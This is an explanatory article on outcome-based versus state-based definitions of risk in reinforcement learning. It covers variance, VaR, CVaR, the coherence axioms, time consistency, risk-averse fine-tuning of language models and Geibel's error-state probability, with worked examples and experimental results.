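# Risk as spread of outcomes and risk as states entered: two definitions for artificial agents

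## Two ways to define the risk an agent runs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an artificial agent, such as a robot or a trading program, learns by trial and error how to act. People who build such agents usually want to know how much risk the agent runs as well as how it performs on average, and researchers measure that risk in two main ways. Outcome-based risk is high if the agent's numerical results, such as profit, yield or points, vary widely or if the worst of them are very bad. State-based risk is high if the agent is likely to crash, run out of power or enter some other condition that people want it to avoid.

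Ordinary usage covers both definitions. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a history of the subject, quotes a dictionary definition of risk as the "possibility of loss or injury". This is closer to state-based risk, in which some particular bad thing may happen. It also quotes the International Organization for Standardization, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This is closer to outcome-based risk, in which it is uncertain how well the agent will do. A designer who reduces one kind of risk can leave the other unchanged or even raise it.

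### A can-collecting robot as a Markov decision process

Both definitions use the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a battery-powered mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The model has only two *states*, high battery charge and low battery charge. In either state, the robot's possible *actions* include searching for cans and waiting for someone to bring it one. When the charge is low, it can also return to its base and recharge.

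After each action, the robot moves to a new state according to fixed *transition probabilities*. Waiting leaves the charge unchanged. Searching with a high battery may leave it high or low, and searching with a low battery may drain it completely. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects the future.

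At each step the robot also receives a *reward*, a number that is 1 for every can it finds and −3 whenever someone has to rescue it with a flat battery. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "search when high, recharge when low". One run under a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of the robot's states and actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. If the robot finds two cans in the first period, one in the second, and needs rescuing in the third, its return is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0.

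Designers often *discount* later rewards, multiplying each by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the same run has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 3 = 0.47, because the penalty came last and was discounted most. Discounting also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. The goal in standard reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities.

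A *cost signal* is a second number given at each step, separate from the reward. For the robot, it could be 1 at the step when the battery goes flat and 0 at every other step. An *absorbing state* is one that the agent cannot leave. It need not be harmful. Sutton and Barto use an absorbing state to mark the end of an episode, such as a game of chess. Their version of the robot has no state for a flat battery. When the battery runs flat, someone rescues the robot and recharges it, and the next state is "high". A modeller who cares about flat batteries as such has to add a third state, "flat", which is absorbing if nobody ever rescues the robot.

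Finally, *occupancy* is how often, in expectation, a policy visits each state or takes each action in it. Suppose a search leaves a high battery high half the time and low otherwise, while a search on a low battery leaves it low four times in five and flat otherwise. A robot that starts fully charged and always searches then spends, on average, two periods on a high battery and five on a low one before it goes flat for good. If every successful search brings in two cans and running flat still costs 3, each period on a high battery is worth 2 and each period on a low battery is worth 1 on average (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3), so the expected return is 9. Occupancy is enough to calculate the average of any reward or cost that adds up along the way, but not how widely individual runs vary around that average.

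### Reducing a run to a number, or recording where it went

Consider three runs of the robot, each three periods long and without discounting.

| Run | What happened | Return | Entered the flat state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two cans, one can, then the battery ran flat | 0 | Yes |
| B | Waited throughout, and nobody brought a can | 0 | No |
| C | Two cans, one can, then recharged | 3 | No |

Outcome-based risk depends only on the probability distribution of a number assigned to each trajectory, so A and B count as the same result. State-based risk depends on which states the trajectory entered, so A differs from B and C, which count as equally good even though C collected three cans and B collected none.

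A designer can raise the penalty for a flat battery until A comes out far worse than B, but this works only if the designer can say how many cans would make up for a flat battery. For some harms, such a comparison is awkward. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the return to also reflect the harm of an explosion when human lives are at stake.

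Defining risk by the states an agent enters also has a weakness, which Wang and Chapman illustrate with the combined sewers found in some older cities. When flows are high, these sewers can discharge a mixture of stormwater and untreated wastewater into the environment. If a very large storm makes some overflow inevitable, the probability of an overflow is almost useless to the operator. But the operator can still influence the volume of the overflow, which is a number with a distribution.

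### From portfolio variance to risk-sensitive control

Outcome-based risk came to artificial agents from finance. In the 1950s the economist Harry Markowitz studied how to choose a portfolio of investments when a higher expected gain comes with more variance, the usual measure of how widely results spread around their average. An investor's result is a sum of money, so how it was reached matters little. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) still lists mean-variance models, which it traces to Markowitz, as one of the three major ways to bring risk into Markov decision processes.

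In 1972 Ronald Howard and James Matheson extended the work on portfolios to sequences of decisions by applying an exponential function to the total reward before taking its average. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), an overview of the mathematics, credits them with the first study of this criterion. When risk aversion is mild, the criterion behaves roughly like the expected return minus a multiple of the variance, and it is easier to handle mathematically than the variance. Control engineers took it up in the early 1970s. In 1994 Matthias Heger introduced several risk measures of this family to machine learning, including one close to a quantile. CVaR, the average result over the worst cases that make up a chosen share of the total, took its modern form in finance and operations research in the early 2000s. When Wang and Chapman surveyed the work on autonomous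 systems, the exponential criterion was still the most common, followed by CVaR.

This is still a standard meaning of the word. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, describes the variability of outcomes as "commonly referred to as risk". *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) compares several ways of penalising the dispersion of the return, on the grounds that earlier work in reinforcement learning had not comprehensively explored measures of variability other than variance.

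### Error states as a separate notion of risk

Peter Geibel (2001) set out the alternative in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*. He defined the risk of a policy as the probability of entering a fatal state in a Markov decision process, and pointed out that this differs from the usual notion, which most often concerned the variance of the return. Four years later, Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki developed the idea using the term *error states* for states that are undesirable or dangerous to enter. They drew the contrast more sharply, writing that their notion of risk is "not concerned with the variability of the return".

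They meant this definition to exclude variance and other measures that depend on the return, including worst-case methods, the exponential criterion and the financial notion of downside risk (a return below its mean or below some target). A state counts as an error state because of something about the state itself, such as a physical quantity being outside its permitted range or the robot being inside an obstacle.

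Their main experiment shows how much the two definitions can differ. The agent controls the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column, while the inflows vary at random. Its reward depends only on how close the outflow it chooses is to a specified rate. It enters an error state when the tank's level, or in the harder version the concentration of a substance in the tank, leaves its permitted range. A controller that always chose the specified outflow would earn the best possible return on every run, including those in which the tank went over its limit. Because the return would never vary, no statistic of it, however pessimistic, would show that the limit had been exceeded.

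Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that the idea had precedents. In 1998, Fulkerson, Littman and Keim had sketched a planning method that treated safety as the probability of reaching a goal. If every run ends in either a goal or an error state, that probability is one minus Geibel's risk. This no longer holds when a run can end in neither. For example, a can-collecting robot that waits in a corridor for ever without running flat reaches neither a goal nor an error state.

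By the mid-2010s, the field's reference works included both definitions but did not sharply separate them. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) describe a family of methods that subtract a weighted "risk" term from the expected return, where the term can be either the variance or the probability of entering an error state. Their table of methods also contains other forms of risk, including the worst possible outcome, the loss of the ability to return to earlier states, and the agent's lack of experience with its current state. They had proposed a version of the last one in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), where they call a state risky when it is too far from every state in the agent's memory. This is also a state-based measure, though an unfamiliar state need not be harmful. In the survey, they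 conclude that this variety makes a common benchmark hard to design, since methods with different safety objectives arrive at different "safe" policies.

The term "risk-sensitive" still doesn't reliably show which definition an author means. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses it for methods that optimise an exponential utility or the CVaR of the return. Geibel and Wysotzki use it in the title of a paper about error states. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) evaluates its final policies by the probability of reaching the goal and the probability of entering an unsafe state. In its two test environments, a grid world and a task called CarGoal, the learned policies never entered an unsafe state, while two competing methods often did.

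Wang and Chapman, by contrast, classify methods that use the probability of a harmful event as "risk-neutral", because that probability is an average. If each run is marked 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the probability of the event is the average of those numbers, and methods that work with averages are risk-neutral by definition. A design that only minimises the chance of a crash is therefore risk-neutral in their scheme but an exemplary case of risk-sensitive design in Geibel's.

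### What is measured, how chance is summarised, and over what period

Much of this confusion clears up once one separates three choices that every risk measure involves.

One choice is what to measure, such as the cans collected, the litres discharged, or whether the agent entered a certain state. The probability of something bad is not always a state-based measure. In Wang and Chapman's sewer example, the harmful event is that the month's total discharge exceeds some threshold. Its probability depends only on the distribution of that total, so it is outcome-based risk. A cost signal can also turn information about states into a number. For example, one could count the periods a robot spends with a flat battery and study the distribution of that count. State-based risk can then be expressed as outcome-based risk, but how much information about the states is kept depends on what the cost signal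 records.

Another choice is how to summarise chance, and people who agree on what to measure can still rank policies differently because of it. García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with two policies whose expected returns are 311 and 310, leaving aside a small term that both share. Their worst possible returns are 44 and 310. The first policy is therefore better by 1 on average but worse by 266 in the worst case. Variance, quantiles, CVaR and the probability of a named event also summarise the same uncertainty, and each discards different information.

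The remaining choice is the period over which risk is measured, which authors often leave implicit. In the example above, one search on a low battery has a one-in-five chance of draining it completely. Over three such searches, the chance is close to one half. Discounting also effectively shortens the period. At a factor of 0.9 per step, a penalty of 3 that arrives twenty steps from now lowers today's return by less than 0.4. Geibel's original formulation discounted the rewards but not the risk, so a fatal state counted in full however late the agent entered it.

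## Risk measured on outcomes: variance, quantiles and CVaR

Suppose the daily running cost of a delivery robot, in dollars, is equally likely to be any of these ten amounts:

1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 5, 12

The average is 3, but an owner worried about risk will care most about the days that cost 5 and 12. Outcome-based measures differ mainly in how much weight they give those days.

### Variance, entropic risk, VaR and CVaR on one list of costs

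The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 10.4 here. Low-cost days raise it as well as high-cost days, and it doesn't measure how high costs are overall, so designers usually minimise the mean plus a weighted variance. With a weight of 1, this sum is 13.4, more than the robot can cost on any day.

The *entropic* measure is the exponential criterion of Howard and Matheson, converted back into units of cost:

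(1/θ) · ln E[exp(θZ)]

Here Z is the cost, E is the average over outcomes, and θ is a positive number that sets the degree of risk aversion. The exponential function grows so fast that large costs dominate the average when θ is large. For the robot, θ = 0.1 gives 3.65, slightly above the mean, and θ = 1 gives 9.70.

*VaR* is a quantile, the lowest level that the cost exceeds with at most a chosen probability. For a probability of 20% it is 3, because only two of the ten amounts are higher. *CVaR* is the average over the worst 20% of cases, which is (5 + 12)/2 = 8.5. Some papers call this the 80% CVaR. If only part of an outcome's probability falls within the worst cases, CVaR weights the outcome by that part, so CVaR over the worst 15% is (0.10 × 12 + 0.05 × 5)/0.15, or about 9.67.

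| Measure | Value for the robot |
|---|---|
| Mean | 3 |
| VaR, 20% | 3 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.1 | 3.65 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 8.5 |
| Entropic, θ = 1 | 9.70 |
| Worst case | 12 |
| Mean plus variance | 13.4 |

If the loss on the worst day were 1,000 instead of 12, VaR would still be 3, while CVaR would rise to 502.5. CVaR is never below VaR at the same share, so a designer who keeps CVaR under a limit also keeps VaR under it. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* by Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) also covers *entropic VaR*, which is higher still. It adds ln(1/share)/θ to the entropic measure and uses whichever θ gives the lowest result. For the robot's original losses and a share of 20%, entropic VaR is about 10.7.

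### Six axioms for a robot's risk measure

As a basis for choosing among these measures, Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, proposed six axioms that a sensible measure should satisfy, adapting earlier work in finance. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs their robot may cause. The robot's risk is the size of the deposit. This interpretation requires every cost to be expressed in money, which they state as a starting assumption.

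| Axiom | What it requires | Measures above that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much as another whatever happens needs at least as large a deposit | Mean plus variance |
| Translation invariance | A fixed fee on top of every cost raises the deposit by that fee | None |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit, and likewise for other multiples | Mean plus variance, entropic |
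| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits | Mean plus variance, entropic, VaR |
| Comonotone additivity | If two costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum | Mean plus variance, entropic |
| Law invariance | Costs with the same probability distribution need the same deposit | None |

The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms. Majumdar and Pavone list mean plus variance as satisfying only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance. Adding a fixed fee to every outcome raises the mean by that fee and leaves the variance unchanged.

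The entropic measure breaks positive homogeneity because θ depends on the units. If every cost on the robot's list doubles, the measure with θ = 0.1 goes from 3.65 to 9.13 instead of 7.30. A designer who switches from dollars to cents without adjusting θ can get a different ranking of policies.

VaR is not subadditive because it leaves out losses rarer than the chosen share. Suppose each of two robots has an independent 4% chance of a breakdown that causes a loss of 100. At a share of 5%, VaR is 0 for each robot. The chance that at least one breaks down is 7.84%, so VaR for the pair is 100. CVaR over the worst 5% is 80 for each robot and 103.2 for the pair, which is below the sum of 160.

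Measures that satisfy the first four axioms in the table are called *coherent*. Each equals the highest average cost over some set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 20%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than five times as likely as under the original distribution. Raising the probabilities of the two most expensive days from 10% to 50% each gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 8.5 again. CVaR therefore also guards against having the probabilities somewhat wrong. By a further theorem, any measure that satisfies all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different shares.

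The case for the axioms is weaker outside finance and insurance. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a humanoid robot that incurs one penalty when its torso leans and another when its gaze drifts. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what adding a separate deposit for each would mean. They leave open whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity should apply to such low-level control.

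### How variance and VaR can favour the worse controller

Breaking an axiom can have practical consequences. In one of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, a robot can use either of two controllers and faces four equally likely disturbances.

| | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 2 | Disturbance 3 | Disturbance 4 | Mean | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
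| Controller B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.6875 | 3.4375 |

A robot that minimises mean cost plus variance picks controller B, even though controller A never does worse and sometimes does better. B has the lower variance only because it does worse in the one case where A does well. The robot would pick A if the weight on the variance were below 4/9, but no positive weight is safe in general. If every cost were ten times as large, the weight would have to be below 2/45.

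Their other example uses VaR to compare two gambles. The first costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. With the cutoff at the worst 30% of outcomes, VaR is 2 for the first gamble and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR accepts a 20% chance of losing ten billion to lower VaR by 0.01. CVaR over the worst 30% is about 2.67 for the first gamble and 6.7 billion for the second.

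Chance constraints, which are closely related to VaR, share this flaw. Keeping the 5% VaR at or below some level is the same as keeping the probability of exceeding that level to at most 5%. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or do not, such as a collision, but not for costs that vary in size.

### Law invariance

Law invariance is the axiom that separates outcome-based from state-based risk. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate it with two equally likely events, say dry and wet weather. One robot costs 1 when it is dry and 10 when it is wet, and another has these costs reversed. The agency must demand the same deposit for both, because each is equally likely to cost 1 or 10. This is reasonable for an agency that only has to pay bills, but it means the deposit cannot depend on which event produced a cost.

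Designers can make an event count for more by raising its cost, as with the can-collecting robot's flat battery, but events with the same cost still count equally. If a late delivery and a damaged fence both cost $10, a law-invariant measure assigns the same risk to a robot that is late on half of all days and one that damages a fence on half of all days.

Law invariance also applies to one total at a time. If the agency runs the two robots together, their total cost is always 11. If it runs two robots of the same type, the total is 2 or 20. These totals have different distributions, so a law-invariant measure can give the two fleets different values, even though it gives every robot the same value individually.

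A measure can be coherent without being law-invariant. Suppose the agency doubts the weather forecast and sets the deposit at the highest average cost for any probability of wet weather from 50% to 80%. The deposit is then 8.2 for the robot that is expensive when wet and 5.5 for the other. The deposits differ because the agency thinks wet days may be more common than forecast, not because it considers a dollar lost on a wet day worse than one lost on a dry day.

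### Time consistency and nested measures

An agent that makes a series of decisions can reassess its risk after each one, and the new assessment may conflict with the old one. A risk measure is *time-consistent* if it rules out such conflicts. Under such a measure, a plan that is less risky than another in every situation the agent could be in tomorrow is also less risky today. CVaR of the total cost is not time-consistent.

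Majumdar and Pavone show this with a scenario tree, a diagram of everything that can happen over two steps. They consider a single policy, which is acceptable if its CVaR over the worst two-thirds of cases is at most 0. The policy is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in both of the states it can reach after one step.

A simple example shows the effect. A robot is equally likely to arrive in corridor A, which always costs 10, or corridor B, which costs 20 with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise. The owner accepts a CVaR of up to 10, taken as the average cost over the worst two-thirds of cases. Once the robot is in either corridor, the CVaR is exactly 10, since the worst two-thirds of cases in corridor B average 20 and 0. But at the start there are six equally likely outcomes (10, 10, 10, 20, 0 and 0), and the worst four average 12.5, which is over the limit. The CVaR is higher at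 the start because the worst four outcomes include neither of the zeros, while the calculation inside corridor B includes one of them.

This can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose that corridor B also has a detour that always costs 11. At the start, planning to take the detour has a CVaR of 10.75, compared with 12.5 for planning to take the direct route. But once the robot is in corridor B, the direct route has a CVaR of 10 and the detour has a CVaR of 11, so the robot takes the direct route.

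*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares three ways of using CVaR over several steps. The *fixed* approach applies the same share in every state and leads to reversals like the one above. The *precommitted* approach sticks with the assessment made at the start, which amounts to changing the share as events unfold. In the example, the robot would use a share of 1 in corridor A and 1/3 in corridor B. The *nested* approach works backwards, replacing each future situation with its own CVaR and then taking the CVaR of those numbers:

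Z₀ + ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + …))

Here Z₀, Z₁ and Z₂ are the costs at successive steps, and ρ measures risk one step ahead. The robot would value both corridors at 10 and therefore the whole trip at 10, so its assessments would agree. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this form, with a ρ that satisfies their axioms.

They concede that a nested measure is harder to interpret. The figure of 12.5 is the average cost of the worst two-thirds of trips, which an owner can understand and check against records, whereas the nested figure of 10 is a CVaR of CVaRs. The nested measure is more lenient here, but it can also be stricter. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 100 only if two steps both go wrong, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so. CVaR over the worst 10% of runs is 10, because only a tenth of those runs incur the cost. The nested measure with a share of 10% at each step is 100, the same as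 the worst case.

Ignoring time consistency can also leave an option seller with too little capital. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) gives a two-period example in which the seller of a stock option trades the stock to offset possible losses. A plan based on a single CVaR at the start underestimated the capital needed to cover the option by 6%.

### How an agent learns to reduce CVaR

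A learning agent does not have a list of possible costs. It has to estimate CVaR from the runs it has tried, while its policy, and with it the set of worst runs, keeps changing. Most methods start from a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR = the minimum over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(0, Z − η)] }

Here α is the chosen share and η is a threshold. For the delivery robot with α = 0.2, a threshold of 2 gives 2 + 5 × (0.1 + 0.3 + 1.0) = 9. Any threshold from 3 to 5 gives 8.5, and a threshold of 6 gives 9 again. The minimum, 8.5, is the CVaR, and the VaR is one of the thresholds that give it.

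The formula contains only an ordinary average, which the agent can estimate from samples. The agent can therefore alternate between adjusting the threshold and adjusting its policy. It raises the threshold if more than the chosen share of recent runs exceed it, and lowers it if fewer do. It then changes its policy to make the actions in runs above the threshold less likely, especially those in runs far above it.

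Waiting for whole runs to finish is slow, so many algorithms also train a *critic*, a neural network that predicts future costs from the current state and action. An ordinary critic predicts the average cost, while a quantile critic predicts a range of quantiles, using a penalty that weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90% quantile, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction with the lowest average penalty is the 90% quantile. After each step, the network moves its predictions towards the cost just incurred plus its own predictions for the next state. The average of the highest quantiles is an estimate of CVaR. The algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming (2026) test in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* predicts sixteen quantiles and averages the top four to approximate the average cost of the worst 25% of outcomes.

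The agent must also weigh this risk against its reward. The usual method is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* describes as the penalty for violating a constraint. The agent maximises its reward minus the multiplier times its CVaR. The multiplier rises when CVaR is above the limit and falls when it is below, though never below zero. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) sets the multiplier from the actual costs of recent runs instead of the critic's predictions, because a critic that underestimates the tail early in training would keep the multiplier too low.

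As Tetteh and Fleming point out, the critic's CVaR measures discounted costs from the current state onwards, whereas the owner's limit usually applies to the undiscounted total of a whole run. An agent that uses the same share in every state also follows the fixed approach and so has the inconsistency described above.

### Why rare tails are hard to estimate

If an agent does 100 runs and its designer cares about the worst 2%, only two runs provide information about how bad the tail is. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that when the tail is estimated from the worst share α of N runs, the estimate's relative variance (its variance divided by the square of the true value) is proportional to 1/(αN). Halving α therefore doubles the relative variance unless the agent also doubles the number of runs. A quantile critic also becomes less reliable in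 the tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in its CVaR is at most its typical error across all quantiles divided by the square root of α, so the bound is ten times looser for the worst 1% than for the average.

Tangri and Calliess propose going back to the mean and variance, to which every run with a cost contributes. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that a cost with variance V exceeds its mean by λ or more is at most V/(V + λ²), whatever the cost's distribution. For the delivery robot, this bound is 11.4% for a cost of 12 or more, and the actual probability is 10%. The bound can also be very loose. For a cost of 5 or more, it is 72%, but the actual probability is 20%.

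They tested their algorithm, Canary, on three simulated tasks: a four-legged robot running on a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot that must reach targets while avoiding hazards (PointGoal), and a walk across a partly icy grid (IcyLake). At most 2% of runs were allowed to exceed a cost limit. The table shows the share that exceeded it, averaged over the second half of training and over 30 repetitions, with the average reward in brackets.

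| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 69.4% (1321) | 51.2% (69.0) | 30.8% (1.00) |
| CPO (counts runs over the limit) | 3.0% (203) | 6.0% (12.1) | 4.1% (0.96) |
| CPPO (CVaR) | 4.8% (48) | 4.5% (7.3) | 35.4% (1.00) |
| CVaR-CPO (CVaR with a distributional critic) | 3.8% (123) | 1.5% (6.4) | 2.0% (0.93) |
| Canary (mean and variance) | 0.2% (81) | 1.1% (4.0) | 1.6% (0.67) |

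In theory, any policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the 2% limit, so the CVaR methods violated their own constraint wherever they went over 2%. Canary stayed under the limit in all three tasks, but it usually gave up reward to do so.

Variance is safe to use here only because Cantelli's inequality holds for any shape of distribution. In EcoAnt, the limit was about six standard deviations above Canary's mean cost. If costs had followed a normal distribution, about one run in a billion would have exceeded the limit, but the actual rate was roughly two million times higher.

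### Experiments with CVaR limits in simulated robots

Most safe reinforcement learning still limits the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming examined how high costs can remain in the worst runs under such a limit, using Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The robot incurs costs when it enters hazards or moves too fast, and the average cost per run is limited to 25. A policy that incurs no cost in 90% of runs and a cost of 100 in each of the rest has an average cost of only 10, but its CVaR over the worst 10% of runs is 100.

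They first trained five standard algorithms on navigation tasks. On PointGoal1, CPO kept its average cost to 19, but its CVaR was 139 and it earned little reward. Three of the others earned about nine times as much reward but exceeded the cost limit both on average (47 to 52) and in the tail (CVaR of 110 to 134). When they targeted the tail with a quantile critic or a multiplier driven by CVaR, stronger penalties pushed the reward towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. Two other approaches, a running cost budget added to the state and a check on whether the robot could still stay safe, failed in the same way.

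They then tested OQ-SAC, which combines a quantile critic with a bias towards trying promising actions, against two algorithms that limit average cost. Each cell below gives the average cost, then the CVaR over the worst 10% of runs.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0 / 0 | 308 / 597 | 548 / 581 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 0.1 / 1.0 | 70 / 97 | 7.5 / 18 |
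| Ant (running) | 0.9 / 0.9 | 2.9 / 6.1 | 4.1 / 15 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 58 / 358 | 55 / 475 | 90 / 297 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | 20 / 204 | 8 / 76 | 49 / 396 |

OQ-SAC did well on the running and hopping tasks, but CVaR may not have been the reason. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced CVaR with the average cost and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, the policies for HalfCheetah and Hopper still met the CVaR limit every time. Their explanation is that a policy can control its tail when runs that are both safe and successful are common. In HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's runs were safe and most earned a high reward. In PointButton1, another navigation task, only 7% of runs were safe and earned a high reward. The evidence is limited because the tail was controllable in all of the running and hopping tasks and none of the navigation tasks.

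CVaR makes more difference when the agent can choose between a safe route and a risky one. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze with a cost limit of 5. The short route has a cost of 2 if it is unguarded and 20 if there is a guard, while the long route always has a cost of 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route's cost is 4.7 on average, just within the limit, but 20 in the worst 5% of cases. An algorithm that limited the average cost took the short route in all ten training runs. WCSAC, an existing algorithm that limits CVaR, learned the long route in 60% of runs. In the rest it got stuck and took neither route, because its aversion to risk also discouraged the exploration needed to find the long one. A version that explored more optimistically learned the long route every time. When the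 chance of a guard fell to 10%, the success rate dropped to 30% for WCSAC and 80% for the optimistic version.

### CVaR in the training of language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes responses, a separate reward model trained on human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally train for a high average score, so many good responses can compensate for a rare harmful one. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR instead, with each batch used to estimate the score below which responses count as the worst.

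*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that lets the user choose the share after training. This version uses the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, with a small network that predicts the threshold for each prompt and share. The table gives results for a small model, Pythia-70M, on avoiding harmful responses and on writing positive film reviews. Each column gives the average score over the worst 20% or 80% of responses, and higher scores are better.

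| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| CVaR, worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable share | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On safety, training on the worst 10% of responses had no downside, since that model also did better over the worst 80%. On film reviews there seems to be a trade-off, and training on nearly all responses left the worst ones less positive than the original model's. But scores on that task varied by about 0.25 between repetitions, so these differences are uncertain.

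The objective in this work is the average over prompts of each prompt's CVaR. It accounts for the chance of a bad response to a given prompt, but a rare prompt to which the model nearly always responds badly still has little weight in the average. Another difficulty is finding bad responses to learn from. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that a model's own samples may provide very little information about low-scoring responses, and trains a second model to produce them. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) avoids having to choose what share of the worst outcomes to average over. It aims for a model whose harm scores are no more likely than a reference model's to exceed any given level.

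All these methods are law-invariant with respect to the score, meaning that they depend only on its probability distribution. Liu and colleagues used safety data covering 19 categories of harm, but the training objective contains only one number per response. Two responses to the same prompt that harm people in different ways therefore count equally if they receive the same score.

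## Risk measured on states: the chance of entering a listed bad state

An outcome-based measure treats a damaged fence and a late delivery alike if they cost the same. A state-based measure instead starts with a list of error states that the designer writes in advance.

### Error-state probability as an expected cost

Geibel and Wysotzki define the risk of a policy from a starting state x as

ρ(x) = P(the run enters an error state at some step, given that it starts in x)

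A run ends when the agent enters an error state, and may also end in other states, such as a goal. The risk is 1 in an error state and 0 in a safe final state. In any other state, it depends on what the policy does next.

They prove that this probability is also an expected cost, so an agent can learn it with the same methods it uses for the expected return. The proof adds an extra absorbing state, to which the agent moves after reaching an error state or a safe final state. The agent pays a cost of 1 if it moves there from an error state, and 0 at every other step. A run that enters an error state therefore costs exactly 1 in total, because the run ends there and the agent cannot pay twice. Every other run costs 0. If the probability of entering an error state is p, the expected total cost is

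p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The agent receives the penalty when it leaves an error state, not when it enters, so that the formula also holds for runs that start in an error state. The penalties must be undiscounted.

The risk in any state can be calculated one step at a time, as the average of the risks in the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. If the can-collecting robot searches in each of three periods, its risk of running flat with one period left is 0 on a high battery and 20% on a low one. With two periods left, the risk is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20% = 10% on a high battery and 20% + 0.8 × 20% = 36% on a low one. With all three periods left and a high battery, it is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 36% = 23%.

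The accuracy of this calculation depends on how well the agent can identify its own state. If the robot's gauge shows a high charge when the charge is low, the robot will calculate the risk of its next search as 0 when it is 20%. Geibel and Wysotzki describe a similar problem with their tank. A controller whose only input is the time cannot detect that the tank is filling up, but one with a record of keeping the outflow shut can infer that an overflow has become more likely.

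The definition also gives every error state the same weight. If a scratched wall and a fall down the stairs are both on the list, they raise the risk equally, and nothing that happens after the first error can raise it further. A designer can set a separate limit for each kind of error, but weighting one kind against another requires comparing harms, which the list was meant to avoid.

### A grid world with a risk limit of 13%

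Because agents usually cannot avoid error states altogether, Geibel and Wysotzki set a limit on the risk. They then look for the policy with the highest expected return within that limit, even if another policy has a lower risk.

A grid of 6 by 6 cells illustrates this. Eleven error cells fill two adjoining edges. One goal, at (2,2), is just inside the corner where these edges meet, and the other, at (6,6), is in the opposite corner. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability 0.21 it slips and goes in one of the other three. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the agent gains more by arriving early. Entering an error cell ends the run with no reward and no penalty.

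The agent learns two numbers for each action in each cell, the expected return and the risk. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

ξ × expected return − risk

The weight ξ starts at 0, so the first policy minimizes only the risk. If even that policy exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it. Otherwise, the algorithm raises ξ in small steps until the risk in some cell exceeds the limit.

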